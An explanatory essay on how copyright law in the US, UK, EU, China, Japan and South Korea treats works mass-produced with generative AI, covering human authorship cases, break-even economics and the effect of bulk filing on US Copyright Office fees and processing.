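# Copyright and fairness when AI lets a few people produce works in bulk

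## What does copyright give an author, and what does it assume about the cost of a work?

Copyright law gives the author of a book, song, picture or other creative work control over who may copy it. It took shape when every new novel or song required weeks or years of labour. Generative AI, software that produces text, sound or images from written instructions, has made things that look like such works very cheap to produce. A generated work is a text, song, image or video whose expression comes mostly from an AI system. Writers, musicians and illustrators who still work by hand now sell alongside people who release generated works in bulk.

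A novelist might spend a year writing one romance and publish it herself on Amazon. In the same year, a mass producer, meaning a person or small firm that uses AI to release works far faster than unaided humans could, may list dozens of romances there. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels. The most prolific authors in their sample published dozens of books a year, almost all of them containing substantial AI text. A romance writer who goes by the name Coral Hart used to release 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names. With AI, she produced more than 200 in 2025, the New York Times reported in *The New Fabio Is Claude* (2026).

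Whether the novelist has any legal answer to this depends on what her copyright covers.

### Automatic protection

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Toolkit* explains that U.S. copyright protection begins when an author fixes an original work. Fixing a work means capturing it in a form that lasts long enough for others to read, hear or copy it, such as a saved manuscript file. The author need not file a form, pay a fee or print the © symbol. For a work by a single named author, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. If the novelist finishes her romance in 2026 and dies in 2066, her heirs control the copyright until 2136.

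To count as "original", a work need only be uncopied and show at least a slight amount of creativity. Its author must also be a person, a rule known as the human authorship requirement. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that purely AI-generated material gets no copyright.

### Why owners register anyway

Unlike a patent, which a government office must grant, a copyright exists without registration. Registration, an official record of the claim that follows an examination, is voluntary, but owners pay for it because an unregistered copyright is hard to enforce. The standard online application costs $65, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Alternative Fee Structures for Registration* (2026), and owners who hire a professional to prepare and file it pay a median of $525 for the service.

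*Chapter 4* of the US copyright statute sets out the rules for registration. The owner of a US work cannot sue for infringement in federal court until the Copyright Office has registered the claim or refused it. If the owner registers before publication or within five years after it, the court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The timing of registration also determines how much money the owner can ask for.

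Every owner who wins can recover actual damages, plus any profits the infringer made from the copying. For a little-known book, that may be very little. If the novelist loses 100 sales to a pirate's edition and would have earned $4 on each, her loss is $400, and a lawyer's bill would soon exceed it. An owner who registered in time may instead choose statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024) sets the range at $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer proves that he or she had no reason to suspect that the copying was infringement. The court may also make the losing side pay the winner's reasonable attorney's fees.

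"In time" means before the infringement began or, for a published work, within three months of first publication. Suppose the novelist publishes on 1 March and a pirate starts selling copies in April. If she registers in May, she can claim statutory damages and fees. If she waits until September, she can still sue that pirate, but only for the $400 and the pirate's profits.

The court makes one award per work, however many copies the infringer made. A pirate who sells ten thousand copies of one novel faces a single award. One who copies three novels ordinarily owes between $2,250 and $90,000. The court can go above that range if the infringement is proved wilful, or below it if it accepts a plea of innocence.

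### Copying, and competition without copying

All of these remedies depend on copying. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court said an owner must prove that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied original parts of the work, so resemblance alone is not enough. The Court imagined two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other. Neither poem is new, but both are original, so each poet holds a copyright. Lawyers call this independent creation, and it does not infringe. Patent law is stricter because it requires an invention to be new.

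Few competitors need so odd a coincidence. Copyright covers an author's expression, roughly the words and the particular way the story unfolds in them, and leaves ideas, themes and style free for everybody. Anyone may write another romance about a marriage of convenience on a Scottish island, imitate the first author's manner, charge less and advertise to the same readers. If a thousand people wrote romances after reading Barbara Cartland, they would compete with her without infringing, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, point out. The novelist would have a claim if one of the mass producer's books reproduced her passages. She has none merely because forty new romances appeared next to hers. (Whether an AI developer may copy her book to train a model is a different dispute, with a different defendant.)

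Her year of work does not improve her position either. In *Feist*, Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had compiled a directory of about 7,700 listings of its own subscribers. It refused to license them to Feist, which published directories for larger areas. Feist used them anyway, and 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in its directory matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The copying was clear, but Rural lost because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody authors, and listing them alphabetically took no creativity.

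Until then, some lower courts had protected compilations under a doctrine called "sweat of the brow", which treated copyright as a reward for the labour of gathering material. The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine, saying that "copyright rewards originality, not effort." The justices granted that the result may seem unfair to the compiler. They answered that the Constitution lets Congress create copyright to promote progress in knowledge and the arts, and that rewarding authors for their labour is not copyright's main purpose.

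Under *Feist*, a novelist who works for a year gets no broader right than if she had worked for a week, and a poem written in a minute can have full copyright. The obstacle for a mass producer is therefore the human authorship requirement, not the speed of production. *Feist*, which concerned a phone book, doesn't settle whether effort morally deserves a reward.

### The cost of the first copy

If copyright does not exist to pay for labour, it needs another justification, and the usual one is economic. Lunney (2026), in *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright*, traces this argument to the London stationers' guild, which was making it long before Britain's first copyright statute. The guild argued that if competitors could wait for a book to appear, reprint it and sell it for less, the author would never recover the investment in writing it, and eventually nobody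 would publish books.

Some invented figures make the story exact. Say that a novel has a first-copy cost of $20,000. That is everything spent before the sale of any copy, mostly the author's time, which is a cost even if no one pays her for it. Printing or delivering each copy costs $1, and the price is $5. Every sale leaves $4 towards the first-copy cost, so

copies needed to break even = first-copy cost ÷ (price − cost per copy) = 20,000 ÷ (5 − 1) = 5,000.

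If rivals could copy the novel freely, they would have no $20,000 to recover, so they could undercut one another until the price was close to $1. The novelist could match them, but she would then earn nothing per copy and never recover the $20,000, however many copies she sold. A writer who foresees this and needs the money will not write the book. Copyright stops rivals from copying the novel, so the price can stay at $5.

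Copyright also means that a reader who would have paid $3 for the novel goes without it, although one more copy would have cost only $1 to supply. The economic case for copyright is that society accepts this loss in exchange for a book that would otherwise not exist.

If the first-copy cost were $20 instead, five sales would recover it. The publisher might well make those sales in the first days, before any copier noticed the book, and copiers would have little to gain from a title that sells so few copies. The book would very likely exist without copyright, so protecting it would shut out the $3 reader and bring society almost nothing in return. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and policy, draws this conclusion for AI output in general, arguing that if production is incredibly cheap, producers no longer need a shield from competition to recoup their costs. The article puts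 the cost of generating a poem at about one cent and calls it a marginal cost, but in the terms used above it is a first-copy cost, which is the cost the argument depends on.

The invented numbers are fairly close to measured ones. In a 2025 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what writers from leading US creative writing programmes would charge for a 100,000-word novel manuscript with the computing cost of the same amount of AI text. The cheaper AI text came from an ordinary model given detailed instructions, while the more expensive text came from models that the researchers had trained further on a single author's complete works.

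| Source of 100,000 words | First-copy cost | Sales needed at $4 a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human writer | $25,000 | 6,250 |
| AI trained further on one author, highest cost | $276 | 69 |
| AI trained further on one author, median cost | $81 | 21 |
| AI with instructions only | $3 | 1 |

The AI figures cover only raw text and, as the researchers stress, exclude the hours a person spends steering the model, joining the pieces and editing. Fifty hours at $20 an hour would add $1,000 to the cost of the $20 book and raise its break-even point from 5 copies to 255. The economic argument against protection is thus strongest for text sold more or less as the model produced it. It is weaker for an AI-assisted work, in which a person used AI as a tool and determined enough of the expression to be the author. It does not weaken the case for protecting the novelist, whose costs have not changed.

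A mass producer still takes a financial risk, even when each title costs little. A thousand books at $20 each cost as much as the one novel, and they need the same 5,000 sales between them. But the risk is spread across many titles, so most can fail if a few do well. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, some of which have never sold a copy. According to Gizmodo's *For Some Reason Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*, Hart's 200 or so novels sold about 50,000 copies in total, roughly 250 each, and she says they brought in a six-figure sum. If each had cost $20 and earned $4 a copy, the average title would have covered its cost fifty times over. Both cases drew attention because they were extreme, so they don't show what a typical mass producer earns.

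### Two separate concerns

The mass producer, unlike the copier the guild condemned, sells a different book from the author's, and copyright was never meant to stop that. Suppose that 5,000 people would have bought the novel at $5, but 1,000 of them buy a generated romance instead. After costs of $1 per copy, the novelist takes in $16,000 towards her first-copy cost of $20,000, although nobody has copied a line. If she cuts her price to $3, she needs 10,000 sales to cover that cost. Human rivals could always take her readers this way, but each had a first-copy cost of the same order as hers, which limited how many would try.

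Generated works raise two concerns. The first is whether they take sales, readers or royalties from people who make each work slowly. The second is about the institutions that deal with copyright claims. The Copyright Office examines applications, courts hear suits, and platforms handle complaints about copied material. All of them developed when the time and money needed to make a work also limited the number of claims.

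Either problem can occur without the other. A mass producer who never registers a title or sues adds no work for the Copyright Office or the courts, but may still draw thousands of readers away from human novelists. Another might file applications for a thousand books that nobody buys, and examiners would have to deal with every one even though no novelist would lose a sale.

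## Who owns works that one person generates by the thousand?

The novelist owns the copyright in her romance as soon as she saves the manuscript, but the mass producer of the forty romances listed next to it may own the copyright in some or none of their text, depending on how he made them. In the United States, the most detailed guidance is the Copyright Office's January 2025 report, which applies the human authorship requirement to the different contributions a person can make to a generated work. The Office's interpretation does not bind the courts, which have so far ruled only on a picture whose owner said he had contributed nothing.

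### How the US test works

The U.S. Copyright Office considers each part of a work separately, and copyright covers only the parts whose expression a person determined. Using AI to help make a work does not by itself remove copyright. A writer who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the book herself has copyright in the whole book. A studio that puts AI-generated backgrounds in a film has copyright in the film, though not in the backgrounds alone.

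Typing instructions, or prompts, into an AI system does not make the user an author. The Copyright Office compares the user to someone who commissions a work. In a dispute over a sculpture, a federal appeals court said that thinking of the piece and giving the sculptor detailed suggestions was not enough to make a charity an author. A plaintiff who had a printer rescale and reletter a set of maps won because the directions were so specific that the printer only had to carry them out mechanically. The Office thinks current AI systems are much more like the sculptor than the printer.

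The US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a string of photographic terms. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The software supplied everything the prompt left open, such as the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

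Some users revise a prompt hundreds of times before they accept a picture. The Office calls this "re-rolling" the dice, and it doesn't count the time spent as grounds for copyright, since *Feist* ruled out copyright for effort. Choosing the best result doesn't make the user its author either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor who sent comments to the Office, compared the user to a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The shopper had the idea and chose the picture but isn't its author, because someone else painted it.

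Other scholars disagree. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. Much of this dispute is factual, since it depends on how closely a system follows instructions. The Office accepted that future systems might give users enough control, but added that greater automation could have the opposite effect, because some systems already rewrite users' prompts before acting on them. The dispute matters less for a novel than for a picture, since a prompt that fixed every sentence would be about as long as the novel.

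### What people have registered

A generated work can still contain human expression that copyright protects, for example when someone gives the system their own drawing to work from. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand, then had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture, *Rose Enigma*. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems remained visible. Kashtanova's application included a disclaimer, which excluded AI-generated parts such as the lighting and the three-dimensional lips and rosebuds from the claim. The Copyright Office registered the picture in March 2023, but only for the human drawing still perceptible in it.

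Arranging generated material can also count as authorship. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined Kashtanova's own text with pictures from Midjourney, an AI image generator. The U.S. Copyright Office found the choice of pictures and the arrangement of pictures and text on each page creative enough to protect. The registration covers the text and the arrangement but none of the individual pictures. The Office generally refuses a claim to a selection of only two or three elements.

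A person can also modify what the system produced. Midjourney, for example, lets a user mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that part. The Office says that such tools can give the user control over individual elements, and it decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough. If they are, copyright covers what the person contributed but not the generated material.

By January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works that contained AI-generated material. A year later, government lawyers wrote of "thousands" in the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), but they cited the 2025 report, which gives the figure as hundreds. Neither number shows how many applicants produced works in bulk.

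### Three ways to make a catalogue

Suppose a mass producer types a paragraph of instructions for each romance and uploads whatever the AI returns. Under the Office's test, he has no copyright in the text of any of them, so he would have no copyright claim over the words if a rival copied all 200 novels, put new covers on them and sold them for a dollar less. He may have copyright in his prompts if they are creative enough, but readers never see the prompts.

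A picture-book maker who writes her own story, chooses 30 generated images from several hundred and lays them out page by page is in a position close to Kashtanova's. She can sue someone who reprints the book, but not someone who prints one of its pictures on a T-shirt. If she has software do the choosing and layout as well, so that she can release a book a day, she loses her claim to the arrangement because no person made it.

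Rewriting a generated draft gives the most protection of the three, but it is slow. Suppose a producer creatively rewrites 20,000 words of an 80,000-word generated draft. She owns those 20,000 words, and anyone can copy the other 60,000. At 1,000 words an hour, the rewriting takes 20 hours. Doing the same for 200 novels a year, roughly Coral Hart's pace, would take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. One person producing that many novels can therefore write only a small part of each, although even a small part is enough to support a registration if it is creative.

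### What the courts have decided

The case that reached the highest court concerned a work with no claimed human input. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a system he calls the Creativity Machine, and said that a computer algorithm had created it autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025) that a non-human machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act of 1976, because the Act requires a human being to author the work in the first instance.

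The appeals court then refused to rehear the case, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take it, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This was not a ruling on the case, and the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the justices could still consider the human authorship requirement in a later one. Thaler claimed no part in making the picture, so his defeat does not settle what happens when a person writes elaborate prompts.

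Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, then edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The picture won an art prize. Allen told the U.S. Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts "at least 624 times", according to Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI-generated material and AI-assistive use*, but he would not disclose the prompts, which he called confidential. The Office was willing to register his edits if he disclaimed the Midjourney image beneath them. He declined, the Office refused the application, and he sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

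Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* reports Allen's argument that the Office is demanding a degree of precise control it has never required of anyone else. The government replies that he supplied ideas and picked a favourite from the results. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The Artificial Inventor Project's short history of the case, *Allen v Perlmutter*, listed no judgment at the end of August.

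A ruling may not settle how much prompting makes someone an author. The government has also argued that the judge should defer to the Office's expertise, and that Allen's refusal to disclaim anything was reason enough to turn him down. A judge could accept either argument without deciding the question. A second suit that Frankfurt Kurnit describes may also leave it open, because it relies on administrative law and not directly on copyright. That suit is over *Suryast*, a picture an AI app made by applying the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph. The Office found that he had too little control over the result.

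Even if Allen wins, mass producers may gain little. At 624 prompts a picture, a catalogue of a thousand pictures would need 624,000 prompts. A producer could have software write the prompts, but then they would not be the producer's own.

### Why an unprotected work can look protected

Nothing on the page distinguishes a generated romance from one a novelist wrote. Copyright doesn't require registration, so a would-be copier can't assume that an unregistered book is free to use. Someone selling raw AI output can also print © and their name on the title page. US law sets a fine of up to $2,500 for using, with fraudulent intent, a copyright notice that a person knows to be false, but a prosecutor would have to prove both the knowledge and the intent.

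Someone who wants to copy a rewritten book also can't tell which parts are free to copy. In the example above, 60,000 of the 80,000 words have no copyright, but only the producer has the original draft that shows which ones. Anyone who copies a chapter risks taking words she wrote herself, so a modest amount of rewriting may deter people from copying any of the book.

Registration is supposed to separate what a person contributed from what an AI system generated. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, applicants must disclose it, briefly describe the human author's contribution, and disclaim what the AI system produced. The U.S. Copyright Office relies on what applicants report in the form and in any letters that follow. Examiners ordinarily see the finished work but not the prompts or drafts, so they can't reliably tell when an applicant has left something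 out.

The Copyright Office first registered *Zarya of the Dawn* without any limit, then replaced the certificate after finding social media posts in which Kashtanova described using Midjourney. In Allen's case, it knew that AI was involved and asked to see the unedited Midjourney image. Both works had attracted public attention, and examiners are much less likely to learn how someone made the 140th romance in a little-read series.

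A person who knowingly makes a false statement about an important fact in a copyright registration application commits an offence and can be fined up to $2,500. The certificate also can't support a lawsuit if the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Copyright Office would have refused the claim had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a mistake about the law can excuse an applicant, just as a mistake about the facts can. A mass producer who sincerely believed that his prompts made him the author might therefore keep his certificate.

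A registration certificate would not give generated text copyright protection. A defendant can defeat an infringement claim by proving that an AI system wrote the passages at issue. But if the producer registered early enough, the burden of proof is on the defendant, and the best evidence is probably on the producer's computer.

### The same catalogue in other countries

Each country applies its own law to copying that takes place there, so a generated romance could be free to reprint in New York and protected in London. UK law is unusually generous to people who generate works. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work that a computer generates without a human author belongs to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. For a general-purpose AI system, that will usually be the person who typed the prompt,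 according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On that reading, someone who generates a thousand romances without changing a word owns the rights to all of them for 50 years.

Section 9(3) applies only to original works, which judges have since defined as their author's own intellectual creation, showing a personal touch. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could pass that test, and no court has resolved this flaw. The government thinks a court would be unlikely to hold that the section can never apply, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect.

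In March 2026 the UK government proposed to remove section 9(3), having found minimal evidence that anybody uses it. In the online survey, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping it, although the government acknowledges that many responses came from the creative industries. The law firm RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* calls removal likely. Section 9(3) remains law until Parliament repeals it.

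Repealing section 9(3) would affect sellers of text and pictures far more than sellers of songs. UK law gives producers of sound recordings and films separate rights to reward their investment, and does not require creativity, so a recording of birdsong qualifies, as does a generated track. A mass producer of songs could still stop people from copying his recordings, while a mass producer of novels would have to show that a person wrote them. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions to section 9(3), which are also largely untested in court.

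China has no such provision, but some of its courts have been more willing than the US Copyright Office to protect the work of people who write prompts. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man whose picture, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, had been reposted online without his permission. The court cited his more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments, and held that the picture reflected his own intellectual effort. Another court awarded compensation to a person who had generated a picture and altered it with editing software, after two businesses used it without permission.

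Chinese claimants have also lost. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused protection for Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the designer could not produce records showing enough creative input. The Beijing ruling does not bind other courts, so mass producers in China can't count on either result. Their chances are best for pictures they worked on individually, if they saved the prompts and intermediate versions. A judge would find very little personal expression in a thousand pictures each made from a single line of text.

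The European Union has no special right for works without a human author. Its member states said in a 2024 questionnaire that copyright is available only if the human input was significant, and a Czech court held that year that an AI tool cannot be an author. A seller of unedited AI-generated romances would probably have no copyright in the text. Like British law, EU law provides separate rights in sound recordings and films, so a seller of generated songs may still own rights in the recordings.

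Japan's May 2024 guidelines leave more room to argue for copyright. Under them, courts and users should consider the number and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts, how the user selected from the results, and what the user changed afterwards. In the United States, repeated attempts and the choice of a single output do not establish copyright by themselves. Japan's approach might help a careful illustrator, but it offers little to someone who accepts the first result a thousand times.

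South Korea's 2023 guidance is closer to the American position. Only a natural person can be an author, and someone who alters AI output has copyright only in the altered part. A creative selection and arrangement can be registered as a compilation. In December 2023 South Korea reportedly registered an AI-generated film, *AI Suro's Wife*, because people had edited its images and footage. A mass producer there would need to do similar editing on every title they wanted to register.

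## Could mass generation overload copyright registration?

Someone who mass-produces works with AI can apply to register every title, whether or not he has put enough of his own work into each one to qualify. Staff at the US Copyright Office must handle every application, including unsuccessful ones, so a few prolific filers could in principle make everyone else wait longer. So far, this concern isn't based on measured delays. In 2026, the Office attributed its slower processing and shortfall in fees mainly to a government shutdown and rising costs.

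### From application to certificate

Applicants file about 99% of claims through the Office's website. The applicant names the work, its author and its owner, pays the fee and supplies a copy of the work, often as a digital file. An examiner in the literary, performing arts or visual arts division checks the claim and writes to the applicant if something is missing or inconsistent. If the claim passes, the Office issues a certificate and adds an entry to its public records. The Office ordinarily keeps the fee even if the claim fails, because the fee is for filing and the law allows refunds only of money paid by mistake or in excess.

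Between October 2025 and March 2026, online claims that required no correspondence took about three months to process and paper ones about six, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees* (2026). The average had been under two months. The Office attributes the increase partly to the lapse in federal funding from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when applications kept arriving but staff could not process them. It expects the wait to shorten again.

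A longer wait wouldn't take away the novelist's right to statutory damages, because the law dates a registration from the day the Office has her form, fee and copy, not from the day an examiner finishes. But she can't sue the pirate until the Office decides. If she is in a hurry, she can pay a surcharge for fast handling, which was $800 when the Office proposed in March 2026 to raise it to $1,100.

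Bulk filing could damage the Office's records as well as its queue. People search those records to find out who owns a song they want to license or a story they want to reprint. Thousands of entries for works that nobody will ever license, some with claims that should have failed, would make those searches slower and less reliable.

### Looking for a surge

According to its annual reports, the Copyright Office registered between 400,000 and 500,000 claims a year in the early 2020s. By January 2025, the number of registered works that it described as containing AI-generated material was still in the hundreds. Even 900 such works would be about one in a thousand of the claims it registered over the previous two years. The later figure of "thousands", if correct, would still be a small share. Both figures exclude works whose applicants used AI but didn't disclose it, as a careless or dishonest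 mass producer would do.

The Office's account of its finances doesn't suggest a flood of applications either. When it asked Congress for higher fees, it cited 33% inflation since the previous cost study, mandatory federal pay rises and the price of new computer systems. AI comes up because opponents of the increase wrote that AI was already hurting their trades and that they couldn't afford higher registration fees.

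None of this rules out a surge. An increase in claims for generated romances might be offset by a fall in claims from human authors, leaving the yearly total unchanged. A better test would follow individual claimants. A researcher could use the Office's searchable public record of registrations to check whether the most prolific claimants file more than they did before 2022, and whether the change is greatest in text, songs and illustrations. Pen names and applications that cover many works at once would make the result less reliable.

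### What an application costs the Office

Congress gave the Office a budget of $102,386,000 for fiscal 2026, of which $44.8 million could come from fees. Fees paid for about 60% of the Office's actual expenses from 2009 to 2018, but only 41% in fiscal 2024. The standard online fee has been $65 since 2020, and the Office set it using costs from 2016 and 2017.

To find out what its services now cost, the Office hired the Federal Research Division, a research unit of the Library of Congress. Employees recorded how long they spent on each kind of application over four weeks, and the researchers added a share of the Office's overheads. On their figures, an online claim for a single work costs between $83.46, for a film, and $146.52, for a book or other text. (In a separate inquiry in March 2026 the Office gave a range that runs up to $194.46, but the top figure is for a paper form.)

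A claim in a song costs the Copyright Office $143.54, most of which is overhead. The direct cost, mostly staff time, is $21.87. The other $121.67 is the claim's share of costs such as supervision, training, leave and computer systems. News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for publishers, objected that the study adds $5.41 of indirect cost to every $1 of direct work, and asked the Office to leave out units that provide no paid services. The Office answered that under federal guidance, agencies should count all their costs.

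The dispute over who should pay also affects how to think about overload. If a thousand extra songs arrived next month, the Office would spend about $22 on direct work for each and, under its new fees, collect $85. Overhead such as the general counsel's office wouldn't need to grow, so for a while a surge could bring in more money than it used up. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons from the full cost instead, and says that any net increase in filings would probably require higher fees, more money from Congress, or both. That is more plausible for a lasting increase, which would eventually require more supervisors and bigger systems.

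Extra fees also don't automatically let the Copyright Office hire more examiners. Congress limits how much fee income the Office may spend each year, and anything above the limit stays in reserve until Congress releases it. The Office expects the new fees to raise roughly $51 million a year, already more than the $44.8 million it could spend from fees in fiscal 2026. If claims surged suddenly, the Office might have too few examiners to read them and not be allowed to spend the extra fees on hiring more.

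### The new fees

A final rule published on 18 November 2026 raises the Copyright Office's fees starting 5 January 2027, according to the Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026). The amounts below are from the schedule that the Office sent to Congress in July. In March, the Office had proposed abolishing the Single Application, a cheaper form for one work by one author who also owns it, and charging $130 to register the musical works on an album. After 81 comments, about three quarters of them from individuals, it kept the form in the July schedule, with a fee of $55, and lowered the proposed album fee to $85.

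| Application | Most works allowed | Old fee | New fee | Lowest new fee per work | Full cost to the Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Application | 1 | $45 | $55 | $55 | $89–$127 |
| Standard Application | 1 | $65 | $85 | $85 | $83–$147 |
| Unpublished works | 10 | $85 | $130 | $13 | $202 |
| Musical works on an album | 20 | $65 | $85 | $4.25 | $219 |
| Sound recordings on an album | 20 | $65 | $130 | $6.50 | $219 |
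| Short online texts | 50 | $65 | $130 | $2.60 | $654 |
| Photographs | 750 | $55 | $85 | $0.11 | $106–$151 |

The costs are for online applications with a digital copy of the work. Fees still fall short of the full cost for nearly everything in the table, and the Office expects to recover 53% of its expenses in the first year. The gap is widest for short online texts, such as blog posts and poems. One application can include up to 50 of them if they were published within three months of each other, and the examiner has to look at each. The new $130 fee barely covers the direct cost of $111, so a surge in applications for generated poems would be harder for the Office to handle than the same number of applications for novels.

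### Ten thousand songs

Suppose a mass producer has 10,000 generated songs. A recorded song can have two copyrights, one in the composition, which the Office calls a musical work, and one in the recording. If he wants to register only the compositions, he can file 10,000 applications, or release the songs as 500 albums of 20 tracks and file one application for each album.

| | 10,000 single applications | 500 albums, compositions only | 500 albums, recordings only |
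|---|---|---|---|
| Fees he pays | $850,000 | $42,500 | $65,000 |
| Full cost to the Office | $1,435,400 | $109,450 | $109,450 |
| Direct cost to the Office | $218,700 | $17,115 | $17,115 |
| Part of the full cost that fees cover | 59% | 39% | 59% |

Grouping saves him $807,500 on the compositions, and it saves the Office even more. His fees fall $585,400 short of the Office's full cost if he files singly and $66,950 short if he files by album. The Office's actual saving is probably somewhat smaller, because the study's $218.90 is an average for album applications of every size, and an album with the full 20 tracks must take longer to process than one with eight.

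If an hour of staff time costs $60, an invented but reasonable figure, the 10,000 single applications would take about 3,600 hours, or nearly a year's work for two people. The 500 album applications would take about 285 hours. If the Office can handle 450,000 claims a year, the single applications would add around eight days to the wait, and the albums would add less than one.

The shutdown stopped work for 43 days, long enough to hold up about 53,000 claims at that rate. To create the same backlog in a year, mass producers would have to file 53,000 extra applications, which would cost them $4.5 million at $85 each. That is a lot of money for people who make books for $20 apiece, but a whole industry might be able to afford it. If the applications were for full albums, they would cover more than a million songs.

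But raw AI output isn't eligible for registration. If the AI wrote the words and music of all 10,000 songs, the producer has no composition to register, and an examiner who knew this would refuse every claim. The producer could write the lyrics himself and claim those. At half an hour a song, that would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, so an honest producer couldn't write lyrics fast enough to overwhelm the examiners.

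Disclosing AI use can also make bulk filing more expensive. In guidance from 2023, the Office told applicants to use the Standard Application when claiming their own contributions to a work that contains AI-generated material, so producers who follow it may not get the album rate. The cheapest way to file in bulk is therefore most useful to applicants who don't disclose AI use, and they are also the hardest for examiners to catch. When an examiner does become suspicious, writing back and forth with the applicant takes more time than approving the claim would have.

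### Why would a mass producer register?

Copyright registration is optional, and most of what makes mass production profitable doesn't depend on it. A shop will sell an unregistered romance novel as readily as a registered one. Registration mainly strengthens the owner's position in court, and a mass producer whose typical title sells a few dozen copies has little to defend there.

The fee can be set against the smallest ordinary award of statutory damages, $750 for a work. If every lawsuit were free and certain to succeed, an $85 registration would still pay for itself only if at least one registered title in nine led to such an award:

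lowest chance of an award that justifies the fee = fee ÷ award = 85 ÷ 750 ≈ 11%.

Lawsuits cost money, and few obscure books are infringed by anyone worth suing. Larger awards would make more infringements worth suing over, but only for books that someone considers worth copying.

A sensible producer would also use the three months' grace after publication to choose which works to register. If he published 200 romances a year, he could watch each one's sales for ten weeks and register only the ten that did well, which would cost him $850 instead of $17,000. The Office would receive only ten applications for his 200 books.

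This is the best reason to doubt that applications to the Office will grow in proportion to the number of generated works. But it doesn't apply to one kind of filer, the person who registers songs in order to threaten other people with lawsuits. The certificates are useful to him whether or not anyone buys the songs. He would want many registrations, and filing by album would lower his cost per song.

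### Whom a higher fee puts off

Raising the registration fee deters bulk filing by someone who would otherwise register every title. An $85 fee is 0.4% of the $20,000 that the novelist's book cost to write, but more than four times the $20 that a generated one cost. However, the mass producer can avoid most of the expense by registering only selected titles, an option the novelist, with one book a year, doesn't have.

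The difference is larger in music. A songwriter who releases one song every two months pays $55 for each, if she can use the Single Application, while somebody who releases 20 tracks at once pays $4.25 for each composition. She could register ten unpublished songs together for $13 each, but she would have to hold back her releases for well over a year. The Office designed group applications for people who produce a lot, such as news photographers, but the discount depends only on volume, not on how the works were produced.

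The songwriter Shelby Scott told the U.S. Copyright Office that a higher album fee would leave creators unprotected because "the cost of protecting them becomes harder to justify or sustain." Two songwriters' associations asked for fees that distinguish individuals registering their own work from "corporate or high-volume registrants". In response, the Office lowered the album fee for compositions, but it did so for all registrants.

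A discount for individuals would also go to many mass producers, who are often individuals themselves. Coral Hart, who produces 200 novels a year, would qualify as easily as a novelist who writes one. A discount based on revenue or number of employees would have the same problem, because a small firm can also produce in bulk. Patent law offers a better model. Its largest discount, 80%, is for applicants with modest incomes who, among other conditions, haven't been named as inventors on more than four earlier applications. A copyright version might charge a low fee for an applicant's first few claims each year and the full fee after that. This would favour slow work without requiring anyone to decide how a book was made, although a producer could try to claim the discount several times by using pen names or relatives.

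It is uncertain how many more people would register because of such discounts. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks it plausible that individuals respond more to price than organisations do, but it lacks firm numbers and has asked applicants for data. It cites a 2025 working paper by de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, which found that lower patent fees had no measurable effect on how much small entities filed. Patents may be a poor guide to copyright, because the official fee is a small part of the cost of a patent application. A lawyer typically charges $8,000 or more to prepare even a simple one, while a songwriter who fills in the copyright form herself pays little beyond the fee.

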